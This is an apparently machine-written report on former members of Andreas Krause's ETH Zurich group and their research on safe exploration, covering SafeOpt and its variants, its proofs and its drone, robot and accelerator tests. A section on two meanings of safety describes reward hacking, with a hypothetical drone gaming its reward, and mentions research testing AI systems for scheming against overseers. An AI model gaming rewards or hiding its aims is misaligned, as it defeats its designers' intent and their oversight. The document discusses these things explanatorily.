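# Former members of Andreas Krause's group at ETH Zurich and their work on safe learning

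## The group at ETH Zurich and where its former members went

The Learning and Adaptive Systems Group is a machine-learning research group at ETH Zurich, the Swiss federal university of technology. Andreas Krause heads the group. He received his doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University in 2008 and became an assistant professor at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in 2009. He has been a professor in Zurich since 2011, according to Wikipedia's *Andreas Krause (computer scientist)*. The group studies "reliable data-driven decision making under uncertainty", according to the science foundation Falling Walls' *Andreas Krause*. Krause also chairs the university's AI centre and co-founded a company, LatticeFlow, according to the research institute INSAIT's *Prof. Andreas Krause*.

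One problem the group studied was safe exploration, which means learning by trial while keeping every trial within a safety limit that is not fully known in advance. This matters when a single bad trial can cause damage. A drone with a badly set controller can fly into a wall, and a spinal stimulator with a badly chosen pattern can hurt the patient. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) describes a physician choosing among many therapies, some of them new. The physician cannot experiment freely, but nobody knows what a new therapy does until someone tries it. The paper's approach is to begin with therapies similar to those already known to be safe and use each result to widen the choice a little.

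### The basic ideas, with a drone as the example

Suppose an engineer wants a small drone to hover in one place. The drone's controller uses a number, called the gain, to set how hard the motors push back when the drone drifts. The drone wanders if the gain is too low, and overshoots, starts to swing and may crash if it is too high. The best gain is somewhere in between, but it depends on the motors, the battery and the air in the room, so the engineer has to fly the drone to find it. Each flight gets a score, which varies slightly between flights even at the same gain. The engineer considers a flight dangerous if its score falls below some threshold, say zero.

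Bayesian optimisation searches for the best setting of a system in few trials, guided by a statistical model of the results so far. For example, an engineer tuning a drone's gain updates the model after each flight, uses it to predict a score for every untried gain, and applies a rule to those predictions to choose the next one. The model is usually a Gaussian process, which gives a predicted value and a measure of uncertainty for every untested setting. It depends on a function called the kernel, written k, which describes how strongly the scores at two gains are correlated. The value of k is close to 1 for nearby gains and falls towards 0 as they get further apart.

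After a single flight the arithmetic is short. If the flight at gain a scored y, if the noise in the scores has variance s², and if the model starts from an average of 0 and a variance of 1 everywhere, then the prediction for another gain x is

mean(x) = k(x, a) · y / (1 + s²)

variance(x) = 1 − k(x, a)² / (1 + s²)

With more flights a matrix takes the place of the division, but the idea stays the same: the model trusts a measurement in proportion to its nearness. Take a first flight at gain 1.00 with a score of 2, a noise variance of 0.01, and a kernel that falls off with distance on a scale of 0.5 (the common bell-shaped one). These figures are invented for illustration. The square root of the variance, the standard deviation, measures how unsure the model is, and two standard deviations on either side of the mean give a lower and an upper bound:

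| Gain | Predicted score | Standard deviation | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.98 | 0.10 | 1.78 | 2.18 |
| 1.25 | 1.75 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 2.70 |
| 1.50 | 1.20 | 0.80 | −0.39 | 2.80 |
| 2.00 | 0.27 | 0.99 | −1.71 | 2.25 |

The last two columns give confidence bounds, the limits within which the true value lies with a stated probability if the model's assumptions hold. GP-UCB, a standard rule, picks the setting with the highest upper bound. Of these four gains, it would pick 1.50 to fly because 1.50 might turn out very good, but the rule doesn't account for the chance that it might be dangerous. Sui and colleagues make this objection to all such methods, which accept low scores now to learn more for later.

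A safe method first checks the lower bound. Gains 1.00 and 1.25 have lower bounds above zero, so they form the safe set, which contains the settings that the algorithm has so far certified as meeting the safety limit. The next flight must use a gain from that set. If the drone flies well at 1.25, the bounds around that gain tighten, and 1.50 may enter the set. The engineer must know at least one safe gain before the first flight to give the procedure a starting point. SafeOpt, the algorithm in the 2015 paper, enlarges a safe set this way while searching it for the best setting.

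These results depend on the kernel. If the engineer had assumed that scores change twice as fast from one gain to the next, using a scale of 0.25 instead of 0.5, the same flight would have given gain 1.25 a lower bound of −0.39, and the method would not have selected it for a flight. If 0.25 is the correct scale and the engineer has chosen 0.5, the certificate for 1.25 is much less reliable than it seems. A mismatch like this between the model's assumptions and the real system is called misspecification.

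So far, the drone has used one gain per flight and started every flight from the same spot. Reinforcement learning instead trains an agent by reward to choose actions over time, with each choice starting from where the last action left it. *Machine Learning*, from the research organisation Fraunhofer, explains this with a mouse in a maze: what the mouse sees is the observation, the turn it takes is the action, and the cheese at the end is the reward. A drone that learns this way chooses a motor command many times a second. An action may be harmless in itself but lead to a place where no safe action remains. For example, a drone flying at full speed towards a wall one metre away has not hit anything yet, but no command will stop it in time.

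Sui and colleagues avoided this harder case by considering only decisions that do not change the state of the system, which gave them simpler algorithms and stronger guarantees. Moldovan and Abbeel had addressed the harder case in 2012 by requiring that the agent be able to recover from any state it visited. According to Sui and colleagues, a safe way of acting did not always exist under this requirement, the algorithms were far more complex, and nobody had shown that they would converge.

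The usual formal description of safety in reinforcement learning is the constrained Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step decisions in which the agent maximises reward while keeping a separate cost below a limit. In symbols, the agent looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that

maximises the expected total of r, subject to: expected total of c ≤ d

where r is the reward at each step, c the cost, and d the limit. For the drone, r could stand for progress towards a target and c for each second within half a metre of a wall. With d set at one second, the drone could spend ten seconds near a wall on one flight in ten and none on the other nine, and still meet the limit, because the limit applies to the average. The definition also concerns the policy that the agent ends up with. It leaves open what happens on the training flights. Matteo Turchetta, one of Krause's doctoral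 students, asked for more than this in the summary of his project on the site of the European research network ELLIS. In ELLIS's *Safety and robustness in reinforcement learning* he writes of constraints "that should not be violated at any time", and of agents that can reason about safety while they are still exploring.

### Careers

The table covers seven people who worked on safe learning in the group, plus Armin Lederer, a more recent postdoctoral researcher, and Yanan Sui, an outside collaborator. Several records are incomplete.

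| Person | Role and years in the group | Doctoral thesis | Later posts | Field, at last record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felix Berkenkamp | Doctoral student, until 2019 | ETH Zurich, 2019 | Research scientist, Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence (undated) | Reinforcement learning, safe exploration |
| Matteo Turchetta | Doctoral student, September 2016 to March 2021 | ETH Zurich, 2021: *Safety and Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* | None documented | Plant breeding, safe exploration (papers to 2024) |
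| Johannes Kirschner | Doctoral student, until 2021 | ETH Zurich, 2021: *Information-Directed Sampling* | University of Alberta, from August 2021; Swiss Data Science Center, from August 2023, now alumnus | Sequential decision-making |
| Ilija Bogunovic | Postdoctoral researcher, from April 2019 | EPFL (Lausanne), 2019, on robust adaptive decision-making | Lecturer, University College London (start undocumented); associate professor, Basel, from September 2025 | AI and foundation models |
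| Sebastian Curi | Doctoral student; papers with Krause 2019 to 2021 | None documented | Intern at Google while a doctoral student, about 2021 | Reinforcement learning and control |
| Jonas Rothfuss | Doctoral student, from 2019 | 2024: *Meta-Learning Priors from Limited Data* | Google DeepMind, by July 2025 | Software for sequence models, data-efficient learning |
| David Lindner | Doctoral student, until 2023 | ETH Zurich, 2023: *Algorithmic Foundations for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Research scientist, Google DeepMind (start undocumented) | AI alignment |
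| Armin Lederer | Postdoctoral researcher, until 2025 | Before joining | Assistant professor, National University of Singapore, from May 2025 | Safe learning for control |
| Yanan Sui | No post documented | Caltech, 2017 | Caltech and Stanford (postdoctoral); Tsinghua University, from 2019 | Neural stimulation, robotics |

Berkenkamp's move to industry kept him closest to the original subject. *Our People*, an undated staff listing from the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence, the German engineering company's research arm, describes him as a research scientist with safe exploration among his fields. Without a date, it doesn't establish where he works now. *Alessandro Giacomo Bottero*, a profile from the Intelligent Autonomous Systems group in Darmstadt, describes a doctoral student who has worked there on safe exploration, jointly with Bosch, since April 2021. It includes a 2026 journal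 paper on safe Bayesian optimisation with Berkenkamp as a co-author, so he was evidently still publishing on the subject, whoever his employer was by then. The Bosch Center cites a 2020 paper by Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause in describing its own research on choosing actions that are both safe and informative, which is direct evidence that the company's work draws on the Zurich research.

Turchetta's doctorate, his last post with a date, ran from 26 September 2016 to 31 March 2021 and included an exchange year. He completed it with the thesis *Safety and Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Turchetta, 2021). His later publications are partly on agriculture. The bibliography *Matteo Turchetta*, on the database CSAuthors, lists work on crop management in 2022, a simulator for plant-breeding programmes in 2023, and reinforcement learning for breeding in 2024. It also lists a 2024 paper on safe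 exploration for non-linear systems, which returns to the subject of his thesis.

The date of Kirschner's doctorate needs correcting in one biography. The Swiss Data Science Center's *Johannes Kirschner* puts it in 2016. The title page of the dissertation itself, Kirschner (2021), in *Information-Directed Sampling*, carries the year 2021 and Krause's name as examiner, and on his own website Kirschner dates the defence to 17 May 2021. His earliest paper there is from 2018, two years after the supposed degree, so 2016 is plainly a mistake. He began at Alberta on 1 August 2021, with the reinforcement-learning theorist Csaba Szepesvári, and returned to Zurich in August 2023. The data science centre now counts him among its alumni. No later post is on record, although a paper on wildfire policy in Italy appeared under his name in 2026. (Krause, whom older biographies call the centre's academic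 co-director, has become an alumnus too, according to the Swiss Data Science Center's *Andreas Krause*.)

Bogunovic earned his doctorate elsewhere and, by his own account, joined the group on 1 April 2019. That December he won an ETH fellowship for a project on learning when data are costly. He worked on robustness, meaning decisions that remain good when the data are corrupt or conditions shift, which is related to safe exploration but distinct from it. The University of Basel's *New Professor in Computer Science* (2025) gives 1 September 2025 as the start of his professorship and lists his previous post as a lectureship at University College London. According to the university's *New professorships for cardiac surgery and AI and foundation models* (2025), his chair is in AI and foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. Lederer's path to a chair was shorter.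 In *About me*, he describes research that combines control theory with machine learning to keep unknown systems safe, and he tests his methods on robots, much as the group does.

Curi is the hardest of the seven to trace. In *about me*, he calls himself a doctoral student under Krause on an internship at Google, and his list of papers ends in 2021. The list includes a 2019 study of safe Bayesian optimisation for room-temperature control and a 2021 paper with Bogunovic and Krause.

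Rothfuss said in the ETH Zurich Foundation's *It's like building a rocket* (2022) that he had been Krause's doctoral student since 2019 and had done an internship at Apple. His thesis, which the CSAuthors entry *Jonas Rothfuss* dates to 2024, was on meta-learning, which uses data from earlier tasks to prepare a model for a new one. In the drone example, data from other drones would be used to learn how fast scores change with the gain, which the engineer above had to guess. His last documented employer is Google DeepMind, the affiliation given in *Sequence Layers* (Skerry-Ryan, Salazar and colleagues, 2025). That paper presents a software library for models that process data step by step and does not involve safe exploration.

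Lindner writes in *Researcher at Google DeepMind* that Krause and Katja Hofmann supervised him. The computer-science bibliography dblp dates his thesis to 2023. He is now on Google DeepMind's team for the safety and alignment of artificial general intelligence, according to *David Lindner*, a profile from MATS, a training programme for AI-safety researchers.

Judging by the record, Sui, the first author of the SafeOpt paper, was a collaborator of the group rather than a member, so his later research counts as work by a co-author. The paper and his thesis, *Online Learning for the Control of Human Standing via Spinal Cord Stimulation* (Sui, 2017), both give his affiliation as Caltech. His thesis adviser was the Caltech engineer Joel Burdick, and Krause was not on the committee. The biography in World Science Forum's *Prof. Yanan Sui* goes from Caltech to Stanford to Tsinghua, where he had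 studied as an undergraduate, and MIT Technology Review dates his arrival there to 2019. Neither mentions a post in Zurich. A biography might leave out a short visit, however, and at least one other Caltech student made one. Desautels (2014) thanks Krause for close work on theoretical problems during a research stay at ETH, and thanks Sui in the same acknowledgements. Krause had taught at Caltech before he moved to Zurich, which probably explains why the two places worked together.

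### Two meanings of "safety"

Turchetta and Lindner wrote their theses in Krause's group two years apart. Both put safety in the title, but they meant slightly different things by it.

Turchetta uses "safety" to mean keeping a physical system within limits. Researchers can specify a limit in advance, such as a minimum score or a distance from a wall, but they don't know which settings or actions respect it. They use confidence bounds and safe sets to find out without an accident.

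The second sense is making AI systems act as people intend, which researchers call alignment. This is difficult even before learning begins, because what people want is hard to write down. For example, the engineer might reward the drone for every second it spends close to a customer's door, hoping for quick deliveries. The drone could then fly to the door and hover there with the parcel until its battery runs low. This flight would be safe in the first sense, because the drone hit no walls, but it isn't what anyone wanted. Earning high reward in a way the designers did not want is called reward hacking. A tighter confidence bound on the reward would not have helped, because the reward itself was wrong. Conversely, a drone with the right goal can still hit a wall while it learns to fly.

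The possible harms also differ in scale. While still at ETH, Lindner said in *David Lindner*, published by the Future of Life Institute, that very capable AI might pose an existential risk within decades, and gave this as his reason for working on how machines learn what to value. His work at Google DeepMind includes tests for scheming, in which an AI system hides its real aims from the people who oversee it. But he has also published on the first kind of safety, in a paper with Turchetta on the safe tuning of dynamical systems.

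The use of human judgement also does not show which kind a study belongs to. Sui's thesis includes algorithms that learn from comparisons between pairs of options, because patients and clinicians can often tell which of two stimulation patterns works better even when they cannot rate either numerically. Their judgements serve as measurements for a medical device, and the aim is still to treat the patient without causing pain.

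## What has been proved about learning without unsafe trials

In the drone example, a gain counted as safe when the lower bound on its own score lay above the limit. The version of SafeOpt that Sui and colleagues analysed also uses a bound on how steeply the score can change between settings. Their proof depends on this bound, as does much of the later argument about whether the proof applies to real machines.

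### How SafeOpt chooses a trial

Before the first trial the user supplies a finite list of settings, a kernel, a safety limit h, at least one safe setting to start from, and a number L, the steepest slope that the function can have. SafeOpt then repeats six steps:

1. Compute the confidence bounds for every setting as in the drone example, but with a multiplier from the theory in place of two standard deviations. Keep the tightest bounds found so far, so that they never widen.
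2. Certify a new setting if some setting already certified has a lower bound of at least h + L × (the distance between the two).
3. Mark the certified settings that could enlarge the safe set. These are the ones whose upper bound, if it turned out to be the true value, would certify something new.
4. Mark the certified settings that could be the best, meaning those whose upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound in the safe set.
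5. Among all marked settings, try the one with the widest gap between its bounds.
6. Add the result to the model.

Suppose the limit is 0, the starting point's lower bound is 0.6 and L is 2. The value can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance, so it is still at least 0 at distance 0.3, and SafeOpt certifies every point within that distance. If the starting point's upper bound is 1.0, measuring it again is worthwhile because its true value might be high enough to certify points out to 0.5. Now suppose a point at distance 0.3 has bounds of 0.1 and 1.5. It could be the best point, because its upper bound is above the starting point's lower bound of 0.6. Of the two, SafeOpt tries this point because the gap between its bounds is 1.4, compared with 0.4 for the starting point.

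If the true slope can reach 4, the value at distance 0.3 could be as low as 0.6 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.6, and the guarantee fails. With a slope bound of 4, SafeOpt would have stopped at distance 0.15.

Sui and colleagues compare SafeOpt with the best setting that can be reached safely, rather than the best setting overall, because a safe algorithm can only step outwards from its start. They don't count a better setting on the far side of an unsafe stretch.

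### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem assumes the following:

- Every starting setting is safe.
- The function never changes faster than L.
- The function's complexity, measured with the chosen kernel, has a square of at most B, and the user knows B.
- The noise averages zero whatever happened in earlier trials, and never exceeds a known size.
- The multiplier in step 1 is the square root of 2B + 300 γ log³(t/δ), where t is the number of the trial, δ is the probability of failure that the user accepts, and γ is the most information that t trials could give about the function.

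Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial is safe and, after enough trials, the certified setting with the highest lower bound is within ε of the best reachable one. The number of trials that suffices is the first t for which t/(βγ) is at least C(R + 1)/ε², where β is the square of the multiplier, R is the number of reachable settings and C depends only on the noise. Halving ε therefore at least quadruples this number.

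The safety half of the proof assumes that the bounds in step 1 are all correct. A newly certified setting then has a value of at least the old setting's lower bound minus L times the distance between them, and step 2 has checked that this is at least h. The same argument applies to each later setting. Safety can therefore fail only if a bound is wrong, and the bounds' validity depends on B.

This complexity is a norm, a single number for a function's size and roughness as measured by the kernel. For example, a function that is +1 at one drone gain and −1 at another has a norm of at least 1.4 if the gains are far apart. If they are only 0.25 apart, with the kernel from the drone example, the norm is at least 4.1 because the function has to drop sharply. To know B, an engineer would need to know in advance how sharply the score can change across all gains, including those considered too dangerous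 to test in flight.

The multiplier is also very large. On the tenth trial, with δ at 0.01, γ at only 1 and B left out, it is 314. In the drone example, the standard deviation at the gain already flown was 0.10, so the lower bound at that gain would be about −29. The engineer would have to repeat that flight more than a thousand times before SafeOpt could certify a second gain.

Sui and colleagues also describe a looser rule that certifies a setting from its own lower bound, as in the drone example. They prove a weaker result, which requires more trials, for a mixture of the two rules, and they note that in practice one can drop the slope. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) dropped it for the drone tests in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* and used a multiplier of 2.

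### Later versions by former members

SafeOpt runs many trials at the edge of the safe set, whether or not the best setting could lie there. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, certify only the settings needed for a separate goal. Their method works with an ordinary optimiser that does not account for safety. The optimiser proposes a setting, and the system tries it if it is already certified. Otherwise, the method runs safe trials relevant to the proposal until it either certifies the setting or establishes that safe trials will not show whether it is safe. If they will not, the method rules the setting out and the optimiser proposes another.

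Their theorem shows that the safety guarantee holds and the number of safety trials is limited, whatever rule picks the next target. It also covers machines that move from state to state, as long as each move has a known outcome. A state then counts as safe only if the machine can reach it and return along safe paths. On 64 simulated rover routes over real terrain maps of Mars, the method found a first safe path with 30% of the samples that their own 2016 algorithm needed. All three authors were at ETH at the time. The method is more efficient, but the user still has to supply the complexity bound.

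Neither algorithm can cross an unsafe gap. Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2023), in *GoSafeOpt*, get across by watching each trial while it runs. Their algorithm first explores around the start as SafeOpt does, and it stores every state that the machine passes through, together with the controller settings in use. The machine's future depends only on its present state, so settings that carried it safely onwards from a state once will do so again. The algorithm then tries settings from outside the safe set. It lets such a trial continue only while some stored state satisfies

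lower bound ≥ slope × (distance to the stored state + greatest movement between two measurements)

and otherwise switches to stored settings that can bring the machine back. With a lower bound of 0.6, a slope of 2 and a greatest movement of 0.1, the machine may go no further than 0.2 from a stored state.

The proof builds on *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016), which extended SafeOpt's guarantee to several limits at once. The proof adds the assumptions that the user knows how far the machine can move between measurements and that the limit applies to the worst moment of a run, such as the closest approach to a wall, rather than to a running total. The second theorem, on finding the best safe setting, holds only if that setting at some point becomes reachable from a region that the algorithm has already found.

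In 20 simulated runs of a robot arm reaching for a target, GoSafeOpt found a second safe region that SafeOpt never entered. On average, 99.9% of its trials were safe, compared with 100% for SafeOpt. On a real arm, it completed three runs of 50 trials without a violation. Sukhija and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions are "hard to verify" in practice, and they used a simulator to choose the constants. The paper counts as work from the group because it lists Turchetta and Lindner at ETH, although Turchetta's doctorate had ended two years earlier.

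Berkenkamp's research at Bosch, by contrast, came after he left Krause's group. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2022), which he co-wrote, presents an algorithm that chooses each trial by how much it should reveal about the safety of other settings. Doubt about whether a setting is safe is measured by entropy, which is 0.69 when the setting is as likely to be safe as not and 0.06 when the chance of danger is 1%. For every pair of a certified setting and another setting, the algorithm computes how much a trial at the first should reduce the doubt about the second, and it runs the trial with the largest expected reduction. It needs neither a slope bound nor a finite list of settings, and it avoids wasting trials where measurements are noisy.

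The 2022 proof of exploration is weaker than SafeOpt's. It shows that uncertainty inside the safe set shrinks towards zero if the set stops growing, but not that the set grows as far as it safely could. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2024) reports a proof that the set does grow that far, and adds a search for the best setting. Both safety guarantees assume a function of bounded complexity, and the multiplier in the theory depends on the bound. The 2022 paper acknowledges that this number is difficult to estimate, and its tests use a multiplier of 2. That choice protects each trial separately, not the whole series. If the model is right, a setting exactly on the border has a 2.3% chance of being unsafe, and 20 independent trials of such settings would have a 37% chance of including at least one unsafe trial.

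### The gap between the theorem and the tests

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University raised the main objection in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024). One of them, Sebastian Trimpe, is also an author of GoSafeOpt. The team knew of no implementation of SafeOpt or its variants that used a multiplier from the theory. Published tests had used multipliers of 2, 3 or 4, and the 2019 tests by Turchetta and colleagues used 3. A machine can behave well with a multiplier of 2, but the theorem then doesn't guarantee that it will. The engineer can't tune the multiplier by trial and error, because doing so could cause the accidents that the method is supposed to prevent.

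Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions of complexity 10 and drew 10,000 noisy data sets from each. With a multiplier of 2, the true function fell outside the confidence bounds at one or more points in an average of 27% of the data sets, though this share varied widely between functions.

Newer theory partly solves this problem by giving much tighter bounds, in which the multiplier is the complexity bound plus a noise term computed from the data. Fiedler and colleagues used these bounds in SafeOpt and called the result Real-β-SafeOpt. But for a function of complexity 10, the multiplier is still above 10, and most of it is the complexity bound, which the engineer has to supply. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways of characterising the norm that measures this complexity and found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into a usable upper limit.

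Their replacement, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), takes the Gaussian process out of the safety check. It certifies a setting x from a measurement y at another setting if

y − E − L × distance ≥ h

where E is the largest error that the noise can cause. The proof takes one line: the true value at the measured setting is at least y − E, and it can fall by at most L times the distance on the way to x. If both numbers are right, safety is certain and not merely probable. The Gaussian process still decides which certified setting to try next, but a bad model can now only waste trials.

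In the main comparison, each algorithm ran 10,000 times on each of 100 functions of complexity 10, with 20 trials per run. All figures are percentages. Final performance is how much of the possible improvement over the safety limit the algorithm achieved.

| Algorithm | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
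| SafeOpt, multiplier 2 | 3.95 | 28.62 | 1.93 | 88.75 |
| SafeOpt, complexity bound 2.5 (too low) | 0.86 | 13.38 | 3.16 | 88.76 |
| SafeOpt, complexity bound 10 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 30.40 | 82.45 |
| SafeOpt, complexity bound 20 (too high) | 0 | 0 | 68.34 | 76.69 |
| LoSBO | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 90.90 |

The second row is the most worrying for a user. The algorithm was set to fail in at most 1% of runs, but it failed in 13% on the worst function because the complexity bound was four times too low. Setting the bound too high is safe but often leaves the algorithm stuck at its starting point. Even with a correct bound, the algorithm can be unsafe if the kernel is wrong. When Fiedler and colleagues assumed that scores changed four times more slowly with distance than they did, Real-β-SafeOpt violated the limit in some runs.

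LoSBO achieved its perfect record in tests that never gave it too low a slope, because Fiedler and colleagues computed the slope from the true function and added 10%. In the earlier example, a measurement of 0.7 with E at 0.1 and L at 2 again certifies points within 0.3, but if the slope can reach 4, the value there can again be as low as −0.6. The argument for LoSBO is that an engineer can judge a rate of change more easily than an abstract norm. But estimating the slope from trials raises the old difficulty, because those trials must be safe too. There is also no proof that LoSBO will explore far enough, although it did so in every test.

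Fiedler and colleagues conclude that SafeOpt as people use it produces "cautious" behaviour but doesn't guarantee hard safety limits. That seems a fair description of the successful tests so far. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) address the same objection to control engineers, who often tune controllers on a running plant.

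### Wrong models, corrupted data and adversaries

Members of the Zurich group had studied faulty assumptions before this objection appeared, but mostly to protect performance. In 2020, Bogunovic, Krause and Jonathan Scarlett studied corrupted observations, where an adversary can alter the measurements by up to a fixed total. Their algorithm widens its confidence bounds to compensate. Their proof limits the total reward lost over all trials but sets no safety limit for individual trials, so it does not answer the objection. Corruption can also threaten safety. If someone raised the reading of 0.7 in the LoSBO example by 0.2, the algorithm would certify points out to 0.4, where the value could be −0.2 even with the correct slope of 2.

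Bogunovic and Krause's 2021 paper on misspecified Gaussian processes relaxes one assumption that Fiedler and colleagues criticise. It allows the true function to differ slightly from every function that meets the complexity bound, and it shows that performance then declines gradually. But Fiedler and colleagues point out that the method may try unsafe settings, and they say the same of a 2019 method by Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause for kernels whose parameters are unknown. A safe version would have to subtract the possible model error from every lower bound, so the engineer would need to know the size of that error in advance.

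Curi, Bogunovic and Krause (2021) studied reinforcement learning in which an adversary disturbs the system while the agent acts. Their algorithm is optimistic about what the agent could achieve and pessimistic about what the adversary could do. It aims to find a policy that performs well under the worst disturbance, and the guarantee concerns how efficiently the agent learns such a policy. Training runs may still go badly, so the work does not address the choice of multiplier or the missing complexity bound.

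*Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (2025), which Kirschner wrote with Krause and colleagues after completing a doctorate, constructs confidence bounds by comparing how well many candidate functions predicted the data so far. Likelihood mixing discards any candidate whose likelihood is far below the weighted average of them all. For a 1% risk of error, the cutoff is a likelihood 100 times smaller than that average, and the guarantee holds however long the trials continue. Bounds of this kind could replace a hand-picked multiplier with a valid one, which would answer the first half of the objection. But the engineer would still have to choose the candidates, and limiting their complexity would again require the number that Fiedler and colleagues found no practical way to supply.

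## Tests in simulation, on machines and with patients

Fiedler and colleagues objected that published tests replace the constants in the safety theorem with convenient guesses. Engineers also use the methods with guessed constants, so the tests are still evidence of how the methods behave in practice. The strength of that evidence depends on what the researchers counted as unsafe, how many trials they ran and what they compared the method with.

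### Simulated robots

*Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova, Curi and Krause, 2022), whose four authors were all at ETH, tested a method called LAMBDA on six tasks from Safety Gym, a standard set of simulated robot tasks. The robot sees through a camera with 64 by 64 pixels. It must reach a goal or, in one task, push a box there, and hitting most other objects adds to its cost. The tasks are constrained Markov decision processes with a limit of 25 on the average cost of a 1,000-step run. If each unsafe step costs 1, a robot can hit things on 25 steps of every run and still count as safe.

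LAMBDA trains a neural network, the world model, to predict what the robot will see, earn and pay after each action. Many different networks would fit the same data, so the method draws several plausible ones and simulates the robot's policy in each. It then takes the highest predicted reward and the highest predicted cost. Suppose five networks predict costs of 10, 20, 30, 15 and 12. The average is 17.4, which is within the limit, but LAMBDA uses the 30 and treats the policy as unsafe. A price on cost turns this judgement into a change of behaviour:

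new price = old price + step size × (predicted cost − 25), but never below 0

The agent maximises reward minus the excess cost times a weight, with a further penalty that smooths changes in this weight. The weight keeps rising while the predicted cost is above the limit.

As and colleagues trained the robot five times on each task, for one or two million steps, and compared LAMBDA with three methods that have no world model. They measured safety in ten test runs with learning switched off. Only LAMBDA met the safety limit on all six tasks, but it didn't learn to push the box, which they attribute to the robot's restricted view. A version of LAMBDA that averaged the networks' predictions, instead of taking the highest, found policies that were less safe and earned less reward.

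These results are for the finished policy. During training, LAMBDA had about as many safety violations per step as the best comparison methods, so the robot still hit things while it learned. LAMBDA needed far fewer steps on most tasks, which should reduce total collisions, but this is not safe exploration. As and colleagues leave safety during learning as an open question.

### A drone with more than one limit

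*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* tested its algorithm on a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0 tracked by overhead cameras. Berkenkamp and Krause were then at ETH and Schoellig at the University of Toronto. In the first test, the drone had five seconds to move one metre, and the algorithm tuned two gains. A trial counted as unsafe if the drone performed significantly worse than with the starting gains. The search range deliberately included gains certain to cause a crash. In 30 trials the algorithm tried no unsafe gains, and it replaced a slow, poor response with a fast, smooth one. The only comparison was with the starting controller.

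The second test used a more complex controller, tuned through a time constant (how quickly the drone reacts) and a damping ratio (how strongly it resists swinging). The score measured how closely the drone followed its target position. At first the researchers set a limit on this score alone. Fast reactions score well, so the algorithm, which started from a time constant of 0.9, eventually classified values as low as 0.3 as safe. The run ended in a serious crash. Fast reactions require high gains, which amplify measurement noise, but this did not show in the score until the drone crashed and the score dropped abruptly. The Gaussian process assumes that scores do not drop so abruptly.

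The researchers then added a second limit, that the drone must never rotate faster than 0.5 radians per second (about 29 degrees per second). This left little room, because the drone could hardly make the move at less than 0.4. The algorithm violated neither limit and found better settings by increasing the damping, which let the drone react slightly faster without the swinging.

In a third test, the drone flew a circle with a radius of one metre. Its tracking error had to stay within 0.2 metres, and the rotation limit still applied. After tuning the controller at 1 metre per second, the algorithm used what it had learned to choose safe settings for higher speeds, and the drone reached 1.8 metres per second without breaking either limit. At higher speeds, the tracking error would have exceeded its limit.

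The theorem takes the limits as given, so it could not have prevented the crash in the second test. There was no repeat because an engineer knew that fast rotation often precedes a crash.

### Starting assumptions learned from earlier data

The drone's designers also had to choose the kernel by hand, assuming, for example, that changing a gain by 0.05 to 0.1 would change the score a lot. In *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues (2022) replace this guess with data from similar tasks. Rothfuss and Krause were at ETH, and the two other authors were at inspire AG, a company affiliated with the university.

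Their method first looks for kernels whose confidence bounds contain the earlier measurements at least as often as they should. Many kernels pass this test only because their bounds are very wide, so the method picks the passing kernel with the narrowest bounds. A neural network then learns a more detailed model from the same data. Where data are scarce, the model falls back on the chosen kernel.

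The machine was a linear axis, a high-precision sliding stage used to inspect the silicon wafers from which chips are made. The algorithm tuned three gains to reduce the position error. A trial was unsafe if the frequencies in the error signal, a sign of damaging vibration, went above a limit. The earlier data came from 20 tasks with 400 measurements each, and the tasks differed in how far the axis moved, from 10 micrometres to 10 millimetres. Rothfuss and colleagues tested the method on at least four new tasks, with five runs of each, and compared it with SafeOpt and with GoOSE, the goal-directed method that Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause published in 2019. No run violated the limit in simulation or on the real axis. With the learned models, the algorithm reached near-optimal settings much faster.

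This partly answers the objection about guessed constants, because the engineer no longer picks the kernel. But the method needed 8,000 earlier measurements, and on a real machine someone has to collect those safely too. For their benchmarks, Rothfuss and colleagues collected them by running SafeOpt with a very cautious kernel. They warn that safety may fail if there are too few earlier data or if the data come from tasks that differ systematically from the new one.

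### Particle accelerators

The tests with the most safety limits took place at the Paul Scherrer Institute, a Swiss research centre. In *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization* (2022), Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues tuned up to 16 magnets on the institute's High Intensity Proton Accelerator to reduce beam losses, the stray particles that can damage the machine. They monitored 224 signals, mostly temperatures, currents and beam losses, and counted a trial as unsafe if any signal passed its limit, or its lower warning level if it had one. A separate protection system stops the beam if losses get too high, so they could also test unsafe algorithms on the same machine. The paper lists Kirschner, Mutný and Krause at ETH, although Kirschner's contact address was already in Alberta.

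SafeOpt's finite list of settings is impractical here, since ten values for each of 16 magnets would give 10¹⁶ combinations. Kirschner's method, LineBO, searches along one line at a time. To choose the line, it tries settings close to the best one so far and estimates the direction in which the result improves most. It then searches that line using only settings that the model predicts to be safe. The researchers' preferred version also limits each step to 10% of the allowed range, because large steps disturb the systems that stabilise the beam. Without this limit, tuning took about 1.5 times as long.

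| Algorithm | Low beam intensity, 5 magnets | Full beam intensity, 16 magnets |
|---|---|---|
| Safe LineBO with limited steps | No violation, fastest improvement | Two complete runs, no beam interruption |
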